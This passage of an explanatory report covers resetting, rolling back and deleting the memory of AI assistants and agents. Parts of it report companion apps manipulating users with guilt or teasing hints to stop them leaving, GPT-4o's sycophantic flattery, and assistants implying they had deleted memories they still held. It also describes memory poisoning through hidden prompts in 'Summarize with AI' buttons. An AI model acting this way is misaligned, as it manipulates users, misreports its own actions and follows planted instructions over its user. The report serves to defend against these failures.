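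They then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. When the companion gave a neutral reply, people sent an average of 0.23 messages after their goodbye and stayed for about 16 seconds. When it hinted that it had one more thing to tell them, they sent 3.60 and stayed for about 98 seconds. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint. Replies that pleaded or tried to stop people leaving also prolonged the chat, partly by making them angry. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increases.

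These appeals did not depend on memory. The apps used them after only four exchanges with a new account or character, and another experiment found no difference between conversations of 5 and 15 minutes. A companion with years of shared history would have more personal material to use, and guilt might matter more, but nobody has measured this. Leaving a chat for the evening is also a much smaller step than deleting a companion.

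Pleading may even lead some users to delete the app sooner, if their stated intentions are a good guide. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 70 after a needy one, and 74 after one in which the companion grabbed the user's arm. The teasing hint, which had held people longest, scored 43, so it did not make them want to leave.

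Knox and colleagues suggest giving relationships with companions a kinder ending. They point to Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s. A neglected Tamagotchi died, which upset many children, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and moved away. An ending like that might help people accept a deletion or a retired model, though this is also untested.

### Erasing safeguards along with the faults

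Memory can also hold information that makes an assistant safer. Wang and colleagues added notes to OpenClaw's memory stating, for example, that refunds are irreversible and that leaked passwords can compromise a whole account. The share of requests that led Sonnet 4.5 to cause harm fell from 26.7% to 8.3% without any poisoning, and from 89.2% to 35.8% with poisoned memory. The researchers wrote these notes, so notes written by the agent may help less. Still, a reset that removed them would have made the agent considerably more dangerous.

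Standing prohibitions are another example. One programmer in Yang's collection told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because they wanted to learn how the software fitted together. When they later asked for a complete piece of code, it refused, and the programmer was delighted. To an observer, this looks the same as an assistant ignoring a current request. The programmer had authorised the rule, but someone reviewing the memory could tell that only if it recorded where the rule came from.

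Agents can lose safeguards like these without anyone ordering a reset. When a long task fills the context window, the software summarises the earlier part to make room. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) warns that the summary may leave out instructions such as "confirm before acting", and mentions real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions that their users had forbidden.

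*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) measured how many of the 622 constraints in 50 agent configurations were lost when the text was compressed. Constraints were lost with every family of models tested, because ordinary summarization gives a safety rule no more weight than any other sentence. One compression tool kept 55% of the constraints at the lightest of three settings and 2% at the heaviest. Adding a step that found the constraints and put them back raised these figures to 83% and 60%.

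A decision about a reset should take the value of such rules into account. The translator's $480 included only the work that the assistant's memory saved her. Suppose the memory also contains an instruction never to send a contract without her approval, which prevents an expected $100 of damage over the year. If she recovers three quarters of the $480 after a reset but forgets to give the instruction again, she loses $120 plus $100, or $220, which is more than the $180 of harm the reset would prevent. If she copies the instruction before the reset and restores it afterwards, she loses only $120, and the reset is worthwhile again.

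## How can an AI system be reset or rolled back without losing everything?

The translator kept a safeguard by copying one instruction before a reset and restoring it afterwards. Users can protect much more this way if they have copies of the memory and know which entries depend on a bad entry.

A rollback can apply to a model, which the provider returns to an earlier version for all its users, or to one user's memory store.

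### OpenAI's rollback of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to an updated GPT-4o, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

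In one stage of training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

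The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests before launch, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It then began adding such tests. It also said that bad behaviour could now block a launch even when the measurements looked good, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

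OpenAI had seen cases where a user's memories made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it in general. Later tests by Jain and colleagues suggest that the effect depends heavily on the model.

Users lost little in this rollback. The update had been out for only a few days, so few people could have built habits or prompts around it, and most returned to a version they already knew. They did lose whatever was useful in the update, such as fresher training data.

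Restoring the old model did not remove the memories that the flattering one had saved. Suppose the translator had mentioned that weekend that she might stop using a proofreader, and ChatGPT had praised the idea and saved a memory that she no longer needed one. By Tuesday she would have had the more balanced model back, but it would have read that memory and might have treated the matter as settled. OpenAI did not mention removing such memories in either of its two statements.

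### From a temporary chat to full erasure

A user who distrusts an assistant's memory can take several measures, which the table lists from mildest to strongest. The details differ between products.

| Measure | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat without personalization | Nothing, but keeps memories out of one conversation | Everything already saved | Explaining the background again |
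| Memory limited to one project | Nothing, but stops information crossing the project's boundary | Errors inside the project | Useful facts don't carry over |
| Reviewing entries | Errors the user notices and corrects | Anything the list doesn't show | Time |
| Deleting selected entries | The chosen entries | Chats, files and other notes that repeat them | Finding every copy |
| Restoring a dated copy | Everything saved since that date | Faults older than the copy | Good memories saved since then |
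| Full erasure | All memories | Chats, files and connected apps, unless the user clears them too | The memory's whole value, including any safety rules |

A temporary chat is most useful for questions that the assistant should not learn from. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (Grush, 2026) describes a pretend stock-market exercise that Grush ran with a chatbot. Almost six months later, when Grush was planning real investments, the chatbot reported how much one of the pretend stocks had gained. ChatGPT users must choose an unpersonalized temporary chat before the conversation starts. If they later save the chat, OpenAI treats it as a regular one, and ChatGPT may draw on it in future.

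With project-only memory in ChatGPT, chats inside a project can't refer to conversations outside it, or vice versa. If the translator had given each client a separate project, one client's preferences would not have turned up in work for another.

Reviewing memory entries is worthwhile because users did not choose most of them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 entries from 80 ChatGPT users. According to the Columbia Journalism Review article *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), the system created 96% of the entries automatically, and 28% contained information that European privacy law classes as sensitive.

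Some memory entries may come from companies. CJR reports that Microsoft's security researchers found more than fifty prompts from 31 companies embedded in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts instructed assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first.

A person could read 26 entries in a few minutes, but newer memory systems are harder to check. ChatGPT's memory summary leaves out some of the information ChatGPT can use. When an answer looks odd, the user can check the list of sources that sometimes appears below it, though that list may also be incomplete. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but does not delete it.

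Users can restore an earlier copy only if they or the provider kept one. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users* shows that a provider can also lose memories nobody wanted to erase.

*ChronoMem* (2026) saves a snapshot of an agent's whole memory every time the agent writes to it, rather than once a day. After a rollback, it scored about 10 percentage points higher on questions and summaries than the strongest alternative that didn't restore a snapshot. Removing recent events from what an agent can read therefore works better than telling the agent to ignore them.

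### Do deletion controls work as users expect?

OpenAI's documentation about memory uses the phrase "You're in control" five times, according to CJR, but tests of deletion give users less reason for confidence. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* (July 2025), Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the Center for Democracy & Technology's brief on personalization, reports that assistants sometimes deleted a memory when she asked. At other times they implied they had deleted it, and she learned only through further questions that they still had the information. One reader tried to get the same result from ChatGPT and could not. Bogen gives no failure rates, so her tests show that deletion was unreliable but not how often it failed.

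Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gives more specific examples:

- A user told ChatGPT a fact and asked it to forget it. ChatGPT brought the fact up in the next exchange.
- A user removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot agreed, then used the fact again because it was still in the chat.
- A user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris from a conversation with Gemini. Gemini's other replies still gave away where the user lived.

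In the Copilot and Gemini cases, the delete button worked as intended, but the information was also stored elsewhere. OpenAI warns users about this on its help page, but someone who has just heard an assistant promise to forget has little reason to read it.

In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well six memory systems for developers responded to plain-language requests to forget. They wrote 50 long histories containing 135 such requests, and a matching version of each history that left out the requests. Without the matching versions, a system that never stored a fact would seem to have forgotten it perfectly.

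To pass a request, the system had to stop revealing the information, even when asked trick questions, while still answering questions about unrelated facts and remaining able to learn similar facts later. The best combination of memory system and model passed 2 of the 135 requests, and most combinations passed none.

This is a demanding standard, but the systems also did badly on simpler measures. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the popular system Mem0 recalled 89.7% of the targeted facts when nobody had asked it to forget them, but forgot only 8.5% of them on request. Several of the systems couldn't act on a request to forget during a conversation, and one of the simplest stored the request as another message.

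LangMem, another of the systems, forgot 37.9% with the same model but correctly answered only 20% of the questions about unrelated facts. Some of that loss came from deleting too much, including a street address nobody had asked it to remove. LangMem also recalled only about half of the targeted facts before it was asked to delete anything, so poor storage probably explains some of the loss too.

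The conversations were synthetic, and none of the systems was ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The results are still a good reason to use the delete button instead of asking the assistant to forget, and then to ask a question in a new chat to check whether the memory is gone.

### A bad entry found ten days late

The following example uses invented numbers. The translator's agent saves ten notes a day, and her computer backs up the agent's memory every night. On the morning of day 20, she clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a software company's website. A hidden instruction makes the agent save a note that the company's file converter is approved for all clients' documents. She finds the note on the morning of day 30.

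By then the memory holds 290 notes. The first 190 were saved before the bad note. Of the other 100, 90 are sound, one is the bad note, and nine are based on it. For example, the agent's delivery instructions for several clients now include the converter. Each sound note is worth $1 to her, and each bad note she leaves in place will cause an expected $20 of harm.

| What she does | Sound notes lost | Bad notes left | Cost of checking | Total cost |
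|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the bad note | 0 | 9 | $0 | $180 |
| Restores the day 19 copy | 90 | 0 | $0 | $90 |
| Restores the day 19 copy and replays ten checked days | 10 | 0 | $40 | $50 |
| Starts afresh | 280 | 0 | $0 | $280 |

If only the bad note is deleted, the agent will keep sending clients' documents to the converter because it still follows the nine notes derived from that one. If the agent had written nothing based on the bad note, deletion would have cost her nothing. Deletion is still cheaper than replaying if there are two derived notes ($40), but not if there are three ($60).

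To replay the ten days, she goes through the chats and files from that period and removes the web page and everything based on it. She then gives the rest to the agent, which writes new notes from it. This takes her an hour, and the agent fails to recreate ten of the sound notes. Replay requires the raw history, as it did in Goyal and Ray's tests of memory repair. She also has to stop the agent from repeating its old tasks, or clients could receive the same files twice.

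The result depends on correctly identifying when the bad note arrived. If it actually arrived on day 15, the day 19 copy contains it too. A harmful note can also go unnoticed until every saved daily copy contains it, so it is sensible to keep a few older copies.

Automatic backups can undo a deliberate clean-up of an agent's memory. Trilogy AI's *Manage OpenClaw memory successfully* describes an agent that replaced a memory file of more than twenty entries with a single line. It recommends daily copies and a program that regularly checks the file's size and restores a copy when most of the content seems to have disappeared. This protects well against accidents, but a size check can't distinguish accidental loss from deliberate deletion.

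When the translator restores the day 19 copy, the memory shrinks from 290 notes to 190. If her program reacts to a drop of that size, it will restore the previous night's copy, including all ten bad notes. She should pause the program before restoring the day 19 copy and mark the copies from days 20 to 29 as unsafe.

An old copy can also bring back information that someone was right to delete. If a client asked her on day 25 to remove their details, the day 19 copy still has them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore defines a proper rollback as the old memory with all later deletions and access restrictions applied. To reapply those deletions, she needs a list of them that is stored separately from the memory and doesn't include the deleted details.

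### Tracing what a bad entry has influenced

The translator could avoid most of this work if the agent recorded which messages and earlier notes each note came from. Suppose the bad note was in the agent's prompt when it wrote 39 others, nine of them bad and 30 sound. If she deletes all 40, she loses $30 worth of sound notes and doesn't have to restore anything.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested whether deleted information survives in an agent's summaries. They gave an agent a made-up secret, let the software build a summary from its records, and deleted the original record. A single question then recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases, while agents that had never received the secret never produced it. When the researchers also removed or rebuilt every summary based on the deleted record, nobody could recover the secrets. The summaries were word-for-word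 copies with a perfect record of their sources, so the test shows how a secret survives deletion, but not how often this happens in real products.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, had a language model write the notes, which is closer to normal use. They hid 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and then deleted the messages containing them. After ordinary deletion, an attacker with all the files and current encryption keys could recover 70 of the secrets, or at least their topics. Encrypting each item separately and destroying the keys of the deleted messages still left 67 recoverable, because the model had copied information from those messages into other notes.

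Their own system, LinEra, left none. Each note's encryption key depends on the keys to everything the model read when writing it, so destroying the key to one message makes every later note based on it unreadable, even in old backups that nobody can edit.

The drawback is that LinEra also erases notes that contain nothing from the deleted message. If a note draws on f messages and the user deletes a random share p of all messages, the chance that the note survives is roughly

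(1 − p)ᶠ

If a user deletes 1% of messages, a note based on 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 100 has a 37% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of notes when the model summarized whole sessions and could read earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it wrote notes from four messages at a time.

In the whole-session test, rewriting the lost notes from the surviving messages took 19 minutes and restored answer quality to its original level. A memory made of small notes is therefore easier to repair, and it also produced better answers before anything was deleted. The models tested had at most seven billion weights, so larger models may copy secrets more or less often.

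Even with perfect provenance, deleting a message can leave behind a fact that the user also revealed elsewhere. *MemCut* (2026) deleted the message in which a user stated a fact, along with the notes derived from it. The fact was still recoverable from other clues in 85% to 99% of cases. Searching for related messages and deleting those too lowered this to 48% to 86%. The test gave the relevant remaining clues directly to a model, so an ordinary chat would reveal less.

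Removing bad memories does not always repair the task they spoiled. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several repairs on 150 failed shopping, travel and customer-support tasks. The third column gives the share of repaired tasks that failed again when the agent repeated the last request with the repaired memory.

| Repair | Tasks repaired | Failed again | Good memories kept | Model calls per task |
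|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Have a model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Trace the effects and redo selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Trace the effects and redo nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

Erasing all memories repaired fewer than half the tasks, presumably because many of them also needed the good memories. Redoing only selected steps took few resources, but more than a quarter of the repaired tasks failed again. The more thorough repair is probably justified for an agent that handles payments.

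The table makes repair look easier than it is, because the researchers told each method which memories were faulty. A real user often has only a strange result as a clue. The tracing method also found almost no derived memories that needed removing, so these tasks provide little evidence about the problem of the translator's nine extra notes.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) tries to avoid that difficulty by having the agent find the suspicious memories itself. The agent tests memories with weak prompts, gradually reduces the influence of those that seem poisoned, and strengthens the others. If it suspects a good memory by mistake, the user loses less because the memory fades instead of disappearing at once. But fading is not enough for someone who wants private information erased. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that the right question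 can still retrieve a faded record.

### What no reset repairs

Restoring the agent's memory does not retrieve the contracts it has already uploaded to the converter, and it erases the agent's notes of which contracts it uploaded. Before the translator restores anything, she should save a copy of the faulty memory where the agent can't read it, so that she knows which clients to warn.

Resetting or rolling back an agent's memory also doesn't undo what the agent has done outside it. The agent can't unsend an email, and it can restore an overwritten file only if someone kept a separate backup. If it has exposed a password, the user has to change the password, because anyone who has it can still use it.

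Private information can also persist after a user deletes it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Neither OpenAI nor the user can delete copies that a connected app or an attacker has already taken.

Removing information from a model's weights requires a different method. OpenAI may train models on chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user has turned this off. Deleting a chat does not remove what a model has already learned from it. An organisation that fine-tunes a model should keep the earlier weights so it can restore them if it later finds bad examples in the training data.

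Researchers have tried to train specific information out of a model without retraining it from scratch, but an agent can still get that information from its stored memory. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) applied three such methods to each of two models. When the agents could also use their stored memory, five of the six altered models got better at answering questions about the information they were meant to forget. An organisation that removes a client's data from its fine-tuned model therefore also has to clear it from the agent's notes, or the agent may read it there.
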